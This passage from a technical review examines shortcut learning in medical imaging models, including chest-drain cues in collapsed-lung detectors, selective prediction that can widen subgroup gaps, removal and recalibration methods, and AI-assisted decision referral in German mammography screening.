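This is the study's strongest support for removing a shortcut before a model moves to a new hospital, though the reported P value for the comparison of rules, about 10⁻⁹³, exaggerates it. Comparing 42 results with 42 others cannot produce a value that small, so the researchers probably calculated it from their 1,000 random resamples of those results. Only the Boston and Stanford collections record race, so the findings about race at a new site depend on a single outside dataset.

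An average over 42 settings doesn't guarantee the same result at a particular hospital either. Haoran Zhang, one of the study's lead authors, says in MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* that hospitals should test any outside model on their own patients, and train their own models when they have enough data. At the time of the study, the US Food and Drug Administration did not require a test on outside data.

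### Separating harmful from legitimate use of age

If a model can encode an attribute without using it, a better test would change the encoding and measure the effect. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this with a network that had two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. They could make the shared features carry more or less information about age by changing the sign and strength of the training signal from the age output. They trained 125 versions of the network and plotted each one's unfairness against how much age information it contained. If unfairness rises and falls with the encoding, the model is probably using age as a shortcut.

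The researchers tried the test on effusion in the NIH X-rays. Patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without, and the test found a weak shortcut, with a correlation of 0.22 between encoding and unfairness. The researchers then removed some patients from the training data to widen the age difference to 11 years, and the correlation rose to 0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, there was no significant correlation, and the models were fairer than the originals with about the same AUC. Balanced data also prevented the shortcut in the experiments on pneumonia and on scanning machines.

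The amount of encoding alone was a poor guide to fairness. Among networks that could predict age to within about nine years, performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained on the skewed data. Choosing the model with the least encoding may therefore help a developer select among models trained on the same data, as Yang and colleagues did, but it can't show whether a given model is fair. If the data are already balanced, reducing the encoding may achieve nothing.

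Brown and colleagues also changed the definition of a shortcut to account for attributes that affect disease. They treat a model's use of age as a shortcut if it affects fairness without considerably improving performance, and leave the user to decide what counts as considerable. On the skewed data, reducing the age information roughly halved the unfairness and lowered the AUC only slightly. Most users would probably accept that trade-off, but a breast cancer model that ignored the patient's sex would be much harder to defend.

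The choice was easier for race. Among models trained to detect enlarged hearts in the Stanford X-rays, those that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair, and some versions were fairer than the original with no loss of AUC. Keeping the shortcut had no benefit, so a developer could choose one of those versions.

The test can also show that a suspected shortcut may not be causing a model's unfairness. A model for skin conditions was much less sensitive to acne in older patients, and the acne patients in its training data were on average almost 19 years younger than the rest, which suggested an age shortcut. Changing the age information did not significantly change the unfairness, so removing it would probably not have helped. A developer might reasonably be cautious about this result if the test were the only evidence, since the correlation for acne was 0.18, close to the 0.22 that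 counted as a shortcut for effusion.

All of these comparisons used images from the same collections as the training data. A developer can therefore use shortcut testing to find out whether a model relies on age and what it would lose if that reliance were removed, but still needs to test whether the chosen version is fair at another hospital.

### Whether causal features travel better

A more general approach would be to keep only the features that cause the outcome, on the theory that causes work the same way everywhere. Nastl and Hardt (2024) found evidence against this approach. On every task they tested, models with all the features did better than models with only the causal ones. They used tabular data, where each feature has a name and a researcher can judge whether it is a cause.

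*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* also examines some ways the comparison might have been unfair to causal methods. Special training methods that use causal ideas to cope with new settings did no better than ordinary models restricted to the causal features. Algorithms that try to discover the causes from the data either failed to run or chose features that predicted no better than the researchers' own selection. The results also held when the researchers allowed for mistakes in sorting the features. They advise that people who want a model to work in new settings "might as well train the best possible model on all available features".

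Machlanski and colleagues found unstable links among the causal features, and object that Nastl and Hardt did not check for them before selecting the features. This is a fair defence of the theory, but it doesn't help a hospital much, because someone choosing features for a new site usually can't check their stability there either and would have to rely on the same kind of judgement that Nastl and Hardt used.

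The size of the shift matters too. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, work through a simplified example based on skin cancer, with two causes and two symptoms. Between the old site and the new one, both causes and one symptom shift by an amount t, measured in standard deviations of their random variation. The other symptom keeps its link to the disease. The expected squared errors at the new site are:

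| Features in the model | Squared error at the new site |
| --- | --- |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | 1/2 |
| Both causes only | 1 |

The model with all four features is the best until t reaches about 1.2. It remains better than the model with only the causes until t is about 2.4, and beyond that its error grows without limit. Many real shifts may be below the crossover, which could explain why all-feature models often win in practice. But those wins are weak evidence that such a model will do well in a hospital that differs greatly from the earlier ones. The model with the stable symptom always beats the model with only the causes, which is another reason not to discard every non-causal feature.

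A hospital rarely knows t, but it can label some of its own cases and see which model does better. Kostin and colleagues prove that the number of labelled cases needed is roughly proportional to 1/Δ, where Δ is the difference in error between the candidate models. With many fewer cases than that, no method can reliably match the better model. Large shifts are therefore the easiest to handle, because a few labelled cases are enough to identify the worse model. If two models are almost equally good, the hospital needs many cases to tell them apart, but choosing the wrong one adds little error.

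In simulations of the example, four labelled cases were too few to rule out the bad models at moderate shifts, and the procedure did worse than the stable model would have. It did considerably better with eight. But the example has only four features, and the minimum number of cases grows with the number of features. The proofs also cover only linear models, in which each feature has a fixed weight, so they can't be used to work out how many X-rays a radiology department should label.

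### Relearning the shortcut at the new site

Labels can be slow or expensive to get. The method in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, called Stable Feature Boosting, needs none from the new site. It works as follows:

1. Using labelled data from several sites, train one predictor on stable features and extract a separate set of unstable features. Penalties during training encourage the first set to be stable and the two sets not to overlap in the information they carry.
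2. Calibrate the stable predictor, so that its probabilities can be taken at face value.
3. At the new site, use the stable predictor to give every unlabelled case a provisional label.
4. Train a new classifier to predict these provisional labels from the unstable features alone.
5. Correct this classifier for the errors in the provisional labels.
6. Combine its answer with that of the stable predictor.

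The coloured digits make the fifth step, which is the least obvious, easier to follow. The task is to tell high digits (5 to 9) from low ones, and shape gives the right label 75% of the time. Suppose the two classes are equally common and, at the new site, only 10% of red digits are labelled high. Without access to this last figure, the method uses shape to give each digit either a 75% or a 25% chance of being high, and takes that probability as the provisional label.

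Among digits that really are high, the provisional labels average 62.5%, and among low ones they average 37.5%. The method can work out both figures from the stable predictor's own probabilities if these are calibrated. The red digits have an average provisional label of 40%, which is only slightly above the 37.5% expected if they were all low. The corrected estimate is

(0.40 − 0.375) / (0.625 − 0.375) = 0.10

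which is the true share. To combine the two predictions, the method multiplies their odds and divides by the overall odds of a high digit, which are 1 here. A red digit whose shape suggests "high" has odds of 3 from shape and 1/9 from colour. The product is 1/3, or a 25% chance of being high, so the model now goes against the shape.

*Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* reports that, on images of coloured digits, a model trained in the ordinary way was 28% accurate at a site where the link between colour and label had reversed. The stable predictor alone reached 71%, and adaptation raised this to 88%, close to the 90% of a model trained with labels from the new site. On a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object, adaptation added 2 to 3 percentage points. On Camelyon17, a medical dataset, the method did about as well as the others once the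 researchers had tuned them all properly. The large gains came on digits whose colour shortcut was added on purpose, and the one medical test gave no evidence that the method would help a hospital.

Its assumptions are also hard to meet in medicine. Strict stability fails whenever the disease is much more common at one hospital than at another with similar-looking X-rays, as pneumonia was at Mount Sinai compared with NIH. The stable predictor would then give too many or too few positive labels, and the new classifier would learn from those errors.

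The other main condition is that the stable and unstable features carry no overlapping information once the diagnosis and the site are known. A portable scanner would probably break this condition, because even among patients with pneumonia, those scanned on a portable machine tend to be sicker and are likely to have worse-looking lungs. The method did well in one simulation that broke the condition. Its designers suggest that a weaker condition may be enough, but they have not identified it.

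The proof holds even if the stable features are only slightly informative, but weak features require more data. In the digit example, the method needs roughly four times as many unlabelled cases as it would need labelled ones. That may suit a hospital with plenty of unlabelled scans, but the hospital would still need some labelled cases to check whether the adaptation had worked.

### What shortcut removal has achieved in medical images

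In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared several methods of removing shortcuts on the same data. One task was to find effusion in the Stanford X-rays, with the patient's sex as the shortcut. Another was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, with an artificial noise pattern as the shortcut. The researchers selected the training images so that the shortcut pointed to the right answer in 95% of them. They then tested the models on each collection's original test set, a balanced set, and a set with the correlation reversed.

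The simplest remedy was rebalancing, which repeats training examples of rare combinations, such as effusion in the sex that seldom had it in the training data. Other methods split the network's features into one part for the disease and one for the shortcut, and penalised any statistical dependence between the two, which each method measured differently.

| Training method | Effusion, original | Effusion, reversed | Drusen, original | Drusen, reversed |
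| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Adversarial | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation with rebalancing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.99 | 0.82 |

(The figures are AUCs. The last three methods are named after their measures of dependence.)

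With ordinary training, the effusion model did slightly worse than guessing when the correlation was reversed. Rebalancing alone recovered most of the lost performance. The more elaborate methods hardly improved on it for effusion, but they helped more for drusen. A removal method can also make a model worse. Maximum mean discrepancy lowered the AUC for effusion by 0.05 on the original test set.

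The benefit also depended on how strong the shortcut was. For drusen, the methods made little difference until the shortcut was right in at least 90% of the training images. For effusion, several methods helped at 70% to 85%. In most cases the methods required modest computation, although the mutual-information method took 52 minutes to train on the X-rays, compared with 6 minutes for ordinary training and 3 for distance correlation with rebalancing.

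These results are encouraging for a developer who knows what the shortcut is, has it recorded for every image and has at least some images in which it would predict the wrong label. The COVID-19 datasets met none of these conditions fully. Müller and Berens acknowledge that a model may switch to another shortcut once the first is removed. They also tested on images from the same collections, changing only the correlation between the shortcut and the label, whereas a new hospital would also have different scanners and patients.

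None of the three tests in the table measured how much performance a model loses when a shortcut is removed at a site where it still works, which is where the loss should be greatest. Accuracy hardly fell in these tests, and the AUC for effusion even rose on the original test set, but the original test sets did not have the 95% correlation of the training data, and the original drusen images had no artificial noise. The test on the Boston X-rays comes closer to measuring the loss, because the links between demographics and disease were intact there. The corrected models had a similar AUC to the ordinary ones but were less well calibrated.

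## Collapsed-lung detectors that look for the chest drain

A hospital could leave a shortcut in the model and pass scans with low-confidence predictions to a radiologist. This helps only if the model is less confident when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Collapsed-lung detectors are a good test of this, because researchers have documented their shortcut well and tried abstention on closely related X-rays.

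A lung collapses when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors call this pneumothorax and often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. Since the drain goes in after the diagnosis, an archived X-ray that shows one usually comes from a patient whose doctors already knew about the collapsed lung. The drain is also easier to see than the faint edge of the lung, so a model trained on the archive can get many answers right by detecting the drain.

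### The patients who need the detector

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) found the shortcut by examining the mistakes of a detector that Zech, who led the pneumonia study, had trained on the NIH X-rays to reproduce a well-known published model. A radiologist noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, and then recorded which collapsed lungs in the test set had one. The AUC was 0.94 for those with a drain and 0.77 for those without. The positive predictive value, the share of positive answers that are correct, was 0.90 with a drain and 0.60 without.

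The overall AUC was 0.87, close to the published model's, and did not reveal the problem because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had drains. An untreated collapsed lung can kill, while a treated one is usually harmless. The detector is useful mainly for patients without a drain, because doctors already know the diagnosis of patients who have one.

A hospital that knew this could use the detector only on patients without drains. Drains could then neither hurt nor help its ability to tell which of these patients were ill, so the hospital would probably get an AUC nearer to 0.77 than to 0.87.

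The gap between the two groups doesn't prove that the detector was using the drain, because doctors often leave a small collapse to heal without one, and small collapses are harder to see. Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, provide stronger evidence. They trained a network on Stanford X-rays selected so that 75% of the patients with a collapsed lung had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They then tested it on patients for whom the drain pointed to the wrong answer. Its AUC was 0.23, which means that about 77% of the time it ranked a patient with a drain and no collapsed lung above one with a collapsed lung and no drain. If collapses without a drain were merely hard to see, the AUC should not have fallen much below 0.5.

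*Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in both the NIH and the Stanford X-rays. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six newer models that learn from images paired with text, and all six did worse on images without drains. The shortcut can also look like a demographic bias. In *Slicing Through Bias* (2024), detectors performed differently for men and women, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers balanced the test patients by whether they had a drain.

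A detector can avoid this weakness. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (2021), another study involving Oakden-Rayner, checked a commercial system's performance separately by the presence of a drain, the patient's position and several kinds of injury. It reported an AUC of 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and concluded that the system was resilient in several clinically meaningful subgroups.

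### A small gap in MedCLIP

In *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) looked for the shortcut in MedCLIP, a model trained on medical images and text. They left its image network unchanged, attached 17 simple classifiers, called probes, at successive depths, and trained them to detect collapsed lungs in the NIH X-rays. The final probe's AUC was 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found.

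This may not mean that MedCLIP relies less on the drain. Pedersen and colleagues seem to have calculated AUCs separately for patients with and without drains. The drain can't help rank patients within either group, just as the source of an image can't help within one hospital, so a detector could rely heavily on the drain and still have similar AUCs in the two groups.

The drain labels were also unreliable. People had labelled drains in the X-rays that showed a collapsed lung, but a neural network had labelled the rest. It labelled 46% of those as having a drain, and it missed a drain in three of the five images the researchers inspected. Such errors mix images with and without drains, which can hide a difference between the two groups.

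The researchers' other evidence is the depth at which the probes became confident. Confidence stayed low through most of the network, then diverged between the groups from the 13th of 16 blocks. Earlier work with artificial shortcuts had found that small, localised cues, such as a red square, show up in late layers. Signs of the disease might also show up there, so this evidence is only suggestive. The most important finding for abstention is that the final probe was overconfident both with and without drains, and slightly more so without.

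### Subgroups that nobody has labelled

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call it hidden stratification when a dataset contains unrecognised subsets of cases on which a model may perform differently. Their simplest way to look for these subsets is to list them in advance and label the test images by subset. This showed that a hip-fracture detector that found 98% of fractures overall found only 90% of the subtle ones. The method depends on someone thinking of the right subsets, and new treatments can make the list obsolete.

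Reading through a model's errors, as the radiologist did with the drains, doesn't require a list, but someone has to notice the pattern, which is less likely when the subgroup is rare. Accuracy can also fall much more on a rare subgroup than on average. In a test on ordinary photographs, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) removed three-quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data. Accuracy fell by 4 percentage points on marine mammals as a whole and by 14 on dolphins.

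Software can do part of the search. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the collapsed-lung images by the network's internal features and compared the group with many errors to the group with few. Drains appeared in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group, a difference that a radiologist would quickly notice. The same technique failed on bone X-rays, where metal implants were about equally common in both groups. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that, more generally, training encourages networks to ignore minor variations in how images are taken, so a variation that harms performance may barely affect the features the software uses to group images.

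*Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (Kumar, 2026) looks for fragile predictions instead. A network can classify the cases that fit the shortcut with one shared rule, but it must fit the exceptions more or less one by one. Kumar slightly alters each training image and checks whether the network's answer changes, which happens much more often for the exceptions. Giving these images more weight in training raised accuracy in the worst subgroup of a bird dataset from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the true subgroups were known. We don't yet know whether the method would find patients without drains, because this test used bird photographs.

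### How selective prediction works

In selective prediction, a model's confidence score is usually the probability that it assigns to its preferred answer. With a threshold of 0.8, a model that gives "no collapsed lung" a probability of 0.7 abstains, and the case goes to the fallback. Besides coverage (the share of cases answered), the figure that matters is

selective error = wrong answers given / cases answered

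Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually selective error. Researchers often plot error against coverage and report the area under the curve, as *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026) does. A smaller area means a better model. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes growing use of selective prediction in high-stakes fields, because it turns a measure of uncertainty into a rule that people can check. But the error and coverage figures are averages over all cases, so they can hide poor performance on a subgroup, as the AUC can.

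*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021) tested whether abstention helps the worst subgroup most, as one might expect, since a model makes a disproportionate share of its errors there. The study used five tasks with known shortcuts: classifying hair colour in photographs of celebrities, distinguishing land birds from water birds, detecting toxic comments, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and reading chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect fluid around the lungs (effusion), which doctors also treat with a drain. The researchers selected images from the Stanford collection to make the correlation between drains and fluid stronger than it naturally was.

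Average accuracy rose reliably on all five tasks as the models abstained more. Accuracy in the worst subgroup fell on the hair-colour task. On the bird, toxic-comment and X-ray tasks, it sometimes rose and sometimes fell, and never gained more than 10 percentage points until the models were answering so few cases that the figures became noisy. On the sentence task, it improved slowly and reached 80% only when the models answered very few cases. Patients with fluid and no drain, who most needed a diagnosis, gained little from abstention.

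### Why confident errors survive the threshold

Jones and colleagues explain these results with the margin, which is the model's confidence if its answer is right and minus its confidence if the answer is wrong. A confident error therefore has a large negative margin. If m is the margin and τ is the threshold (on a scale where zero means no confidence), the model abstains when m lies between −τ and τ, and its accuracy on the rest is

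P(m ≥ τ) / [P(m ≥ τ) + P(m ≤ −τ)]

Raising the threshold removes the cases with margins closest to zero. Suppose that the margins in each subgroup follow bell curves of the same width, and the threshold is one standard deviation from zero. A subgroup that starts at 84% accuracy rises to 96%, but one that starts at 60% rises only to 68%. A subgroup that starts at 40% falls to 32%, because most of its margins are negative and abstention removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

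Jones and colleagues prove that this holds more generally. If the curve meets a condition on its shape, as bell curves do, a subgroup's accuracy rises with the threshold when it starts at 50% or more and falls when it starts lower. This is why abstention can widen an existing gap, and why choosing a better threshold will not help a subgroup in which the model is usually wrong.

Real margins may not meet the condition, and a shortcut is a reason to expect trouble even above 50%. If the drain is easy to see and the signs in the lung are faint, the model may be confident when it relies on the drain and unsure when it relies on the lung. Its confident answers in the small group would then be mostly wrong. The invented figures below show what might happen to 1,000 scans if the model abstains on the 200 it is least confident about.

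| | Drain agrees with the diagnosis | Drain disagrees | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scans | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Errors at full coverage | 18 (2.0%) | 40 (40%) | 58 (5.8%) |
| Scans rejected | 188 | 12 | 200 |
| Errors avoided | 16 | 2 | 18 |
| Scans answered | 712 | 88 | 800 |
| Errors remaining | 2 (0.3%) | 38 (43%) | 40 (5.0%) |

The overall error rate falls, but the error rate in the small group rises from 40% to 43%. The model answers 88% of the scans in the small group and 79% in the large one, so the group that most needs a second look is less likely to get it. The model would have been right on 10 of the 12 scans it rejects from the small group.

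If the radiologist reads all 200 rejected scans correctly, nobody is worse off than if the model had read every scan, and the small group has two fewer errors. The danger is that a hospital sees errors fall from 58 to 40 and assumes that the safeguard covers patients with untreated collapsed lungs. The hospital also can't send just the small group to a radiologist, because it knows who has a drain but not which of the patients without one have a collapsed lung.

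### Making the subgroups more equal first

Jones and colleagues tried another common way of measuring confidence, which runs the network several times with random parts switched off. It also assigned too much confidence to wrong answers in the worst subgroups. They had more success with group DRO, a training method that concentrates on the subgroup with the highest error. After this training, abstention improved accuracy at roughly the same rate in subgroups that had the same accuracy at full coverage. Group DRO requires every training image to be labeled with its subgroup, which here means the diagnosis and whether there is a drain.

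Lee et al. (2021), in *Fair Selective Classification via Sufficiency*, train the model to learn features that meet a condition called sufficiency, which requires that a patient's subgroup add no information about the diagnosis once the features are known. They prove that abstention improves performance in every subgroup if the condition holds, and they tested the method on the Stanford X-rays among other data. The training penalty uses the subgroup, so this method also requires someone to identify and record the shortcut.

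### Making the model look elsewhere

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022) needs no labels for the shortcut. It trains a network in the usual way, then hides the parts of each training image that the network's heatmap highlights. One more training pass on the masked images forces the network to use other evidence. The method keeps both the original network and the retrained one.

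The method multiplies the probabilities that the two networks give to each diagnosis and abstains if the highest product is below a threshold. Suppose a patient has a collapsed lung and no drain. The original network might give "no collapsed lung" a probability of 0.9, while the retrained one, which has learned to look at the lung, gives it 0.1. The product is 0.09 for either diagnosis, so the scan goes to a radiologist. If both networks had given the same diagnosis a probability of 0.9, the product would have been 0.81.

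A safeguard against shortcuts should detect this kind of disagreement, but the evidence for MaskTune comes from separate experiments. On the hair-colour task, retraining raised accuracy on the worst subgroup, blond men, from 47.2% with ordinary training to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues tested abstention on other images: everyday objects, house numbers, and cats and dogs. When the model answered about 90% of the object pictures, its error rate was 4.7%, compared with 6.5% for ordinary confidence scores. The abstention tests had no known shortcut and included no subgroup results, so they don't show whether MaskTune would have avoided the widening gaps that Jones and colleagues found.

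The method also assumes that the original network relies on the shortcut and that a mask can cover it. A drain is compact, which makes it easier to mask, but it often lies over the part of the chest where the air collects, so a coarse mask could also hide signs of the disease. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues acknowledge that masking may fail when a device makes a tiny change to every pixel, as the scanners with their own fingerprints did.

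### Calibrating by drain status

Kina and Petersen treat the shortcut as a problem of calibration. In their training data, a collapsed lung was much more common among patients with drains, and an ordinary model learns to give those patients higher scores. The scores may be well calibrated for the archive and still be misleading for a new patient whom nobody has yet treated. The researchers therefore adjust the scores as if the disease were equally common with and without a drain. Before any further correction for a poorly calibrated model, the adjustment is

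new odds = old odds × (target odds / odds in the patient's group)

Suppose that 75% of patients with drains and 25% of those without have a collapsed lung, and the target rate is 50%. The odds of disease are 3 in the first group, 1/3 in the second and 1 at the target. A patient without a drain who scores 0.40 has odds of 2/3. Multiplying by 3 gives odds of 2, or a new score of 0.67. For a patient with a drain who scores 0.75, dividing the odds by 3 lowers the score to 0.50. The new scores are useful for comparing patients, but they match the chance of disease only in a ward where the disease is as common as the target rate.

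On the Stanford X-rays, recalibration raised the AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 when the drain was misleading, but lowered it from 0.995 to 0.73 when the drain was a correct cue. The shortcut-removal experiments on effusion and drusen did not measure this kind of loss. The large drop matters less than it seems, because many of the patients for whom the model becomes less accurate have already been treated. The test sets were small, with 100 Stanford images in all.

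The recalibration shifts the two groups' scores relative to each other but should leave the order within each group unchanged. If a hospital used the detector only on patients without drains, its AUC would therefore stay the same. The hospital could find just as many untreated collapsed lungs by lowering the threshold for a positive result instead of recalibrating.

Kina and Petersen also tried a training penalty that discourages different average scores for patients with and without a drain who have the same diagnosis. They applied one version to a classifier built on MedImageInsight, a large pretrained model for medical images. The AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.89 where the drain was misleading and fell from 0.90 to 0.77 where it pointed to the correct diagnosis. The classifier now did better when the drain was misleading, which suggests that the penalty overcorrected.

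Neither experiment included abstention. Better calibration across subgroups ought to help with it, as Jones and colleagues suggest, because an untreated patient's score might move from a confident "no" to somewhere near the middle. But nobody has shown this for the drain. The remedies also differ in what someone must know about the shortcut beforehand:

| Remedy | Needed to build it | Needed for each new scan |
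| --- | --- | --- |
| Group DRO | Drain status of the training images | Nothing extra |
| Sufficiency penalty | Drain status of the training images | Nothing extra |
| MaskTune | No drain labels, but a cue that a mask can cover | Nothing extra |
| Score-matching penalty | Drain status of the training images | Nothing extra |
| Recalibration by group | Drain status of the validation images | Drain status |

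Recalibration requires the most from a hospital, though staff can usually supply drain status easily because they put the drain in. Drain status is harder to get for old images. Kina and Petersen used a network to label the drains in the Stanford archive and discarded the images with uncertain labels. MaskTune can be trained without these labels, but a hospital still needs them in the test set to find out whether it works for untreated patients.

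## Breast screening in which software passes doubtful scans to radiologists

The software German radiologists use in breast screening gives an answer when its score is very low or very high and leaves the other scans to a radiologist. Researchers have studied this fallback in unusual detail, and studies of this and similar arrangements have covered more than half a million women. Nobody has shown that the software relies on a shortcut, but what it bases its answers on is not fully known, as is usual when a hospital buys a neural network.

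In the German programme, two radiologists independently read each woman's breast X-rays (mammograms). If either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. About 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so most of the work is confirming that women don't have it.

### Two thresholds and a warning

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, call their arrangement decision referral. The software gives each examination a score between 0 and 1, and two thresholds determine what happens next:

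1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the software fills in a normal report.
2. A radiologist reads all the other scans without seeing the software's assessment.
3. If the radiologist calls a scan normal but its score is above the upper threshold, a warning appears and the radiologist reconsiders. This is the safety net.

The researchers trained the software on mammograms from six German screening sites. They tested it on other women from those sites and on 82,851 examinations from two new sites, partly to check for shortcuts peculiar to the original six. The AUC was 0.944 at the original sites and 0.951 at the new ones. The similar scores are good evidence against a shortcut tied to particular sites, but not against one that works throughout the German programme. All the images, with or without cancer, came from routine screening of women without symptoms and none from later diagnostic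 visits, so the data also avoided the worst flaw of the COVID-19 collections.

Leibig and colleagues then simulated decision referral using individual radiologists' original decisions. They assumed the radiologist would accept every normal report and every warning. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

| Reader | Sensitivity, old sites | Specificity, old sites | Sensitivity, new sites | Specificity, new sites |
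| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software alone | 84.2% | 89.5% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| One radiologist alone | 85.7% | 93.4% | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Decision referral | 89.7% | 93.8% | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The software was worse than a radiologist overall, but adding it improved both figures. It handled only the scans it gave very low or very high scores, and radiologists read the rest. On the scans it handled at the new sites, its AUC was 0.982, and it did better than the radiologists. It correctly set aside 63% of the scans at those sites as normal.

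A programme's gains depend on where the thresholds are set. At one setting, the software set aside 74% of the scans at the new sites and specificity rose to 95.9%, with sensitivity about the same as a radiologist's. At another, it set aside only 45% and sensitivity rose to 93.3%, but specificity fell to 91.0%.

These sensitivities are shares of the cancers that screening had already found, so two radiologists together would score 100% by definition. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the German programme detected only about 70% of cancers between 2011 and 2016. Leibig and colleagues left out cancers that surfaced between screenings, so the sensitivities don't reflect whether the software would have found them. Vara, which makes the software, funded the study and employed several of its authors.

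The software alone was less sensitive than radiologists in several subgroups, but decision referral was not significantly worse in any subgroup defined by cancer size, breast density, site or scanner manufacturer. This looks better than the results of Jones and colleagues, who found that abstention often did little for the worst subgroup, but the comparison isn't quite fair because they counted only the model's answers, while Leibig and colleagues also counted the radiologists'. A subgroup created by an unknown shortcut would not have appeared in the analysis. As with the chest drains, a threshold also can't catch a confident error. In the simulation, no radiologist reconsiders a cancer that scores below the lower threshold.

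### Decision referral in twelve German centres

In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) followed the software in everyday use. Their study, PRAIM, included 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal, but radiologists still read them.

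For each examination, each of the two radiologists chose between a viewer with AI support and the usual one, so the women were not assigned to groups at random. A woman counted in the AI group if at least one of her radiologists used the AI viewer. The AI group had 260,739 women, and the control group had 201,079.

The radiologists could see the normal tags in their worklists before choosing which viewer to use. Some read the tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because it had better tools for examining suspicious images. As a result, 59.4% of the scans in the AI group had normal tags, compared with 53.3% in the control group. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis, reweighting the data to balance the two groups on who read the scans and whether the software had tagged them normal.

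| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Recalls, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Recalls, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, the AI group's detection rate was 17.6% higher (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). It was also higher before adjustment, which is reassuring. The recall result is more fragile because it depends entirely on the adjustment. The unadjusted figures show 16% more recalls in the AI group. The habit of reading easy scans in the AI viewer can't explain that, since it should have lowered the group's recalls. Presumably the radiologists who used the software most also tended to recall more women.

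The safety net's contribution is easier to trace. In the AI group, 3,959 scans scored above the upper threshold. Radiologists called 2,233 of these normal, and the software then showed them a warning. They accepted 1,077 of the warnings, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About 38% of the women recalled this way had cancer, compared with 14.5% of all women recalled in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, though the other radiologist reading the scan might have caught some. The radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings, and only follow-up will show how many of those warnings were correct.

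Finding more cancers may have led some women to have treatment they didn't need. Detection rose by one cancer per 1,000 women, and about 0.6 of that rise was ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts that may never spread. Invasive cancers rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How radiologists respond to the software

The most dangerous error in this arrangement is a cancer tagged normal, because it does not trigger the safety net and the tag gives the radiologist a reason to look less closely. Radiologists in PRAIM spent a median of 16 seconds on scans tagged normal and 30 seconds on scans with neither a tag nor a warning. They still sent 8,032 of the 154,891 scans tagged normal in the AI group to a consensus conference, and found 20 cancers among them.

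The control group provides a rough check on whether the tag made radiologists less careful. The software had also scored those women's scans, but the radiologists read them without AI support. Some of the radiologists had probably still seen the tags in the worklist.

| Scans tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to consensus | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
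| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Radiologists in the AI group were just as willing to query a tagged scan, but they found fewer cancers. They found 20, and would have found about 36 at the control group's rate. The numbers are small enough that the difference could be due to chance, and the groups were not randomly assigned. Even if the tag caused the whole shortfall, 16 missed cancers is far fewer than the 204 diagnoses that followed safety-net warnings. But this comparison leaves out cancers that radiologists in either group missed, which will become apparent only over the next two or three years.

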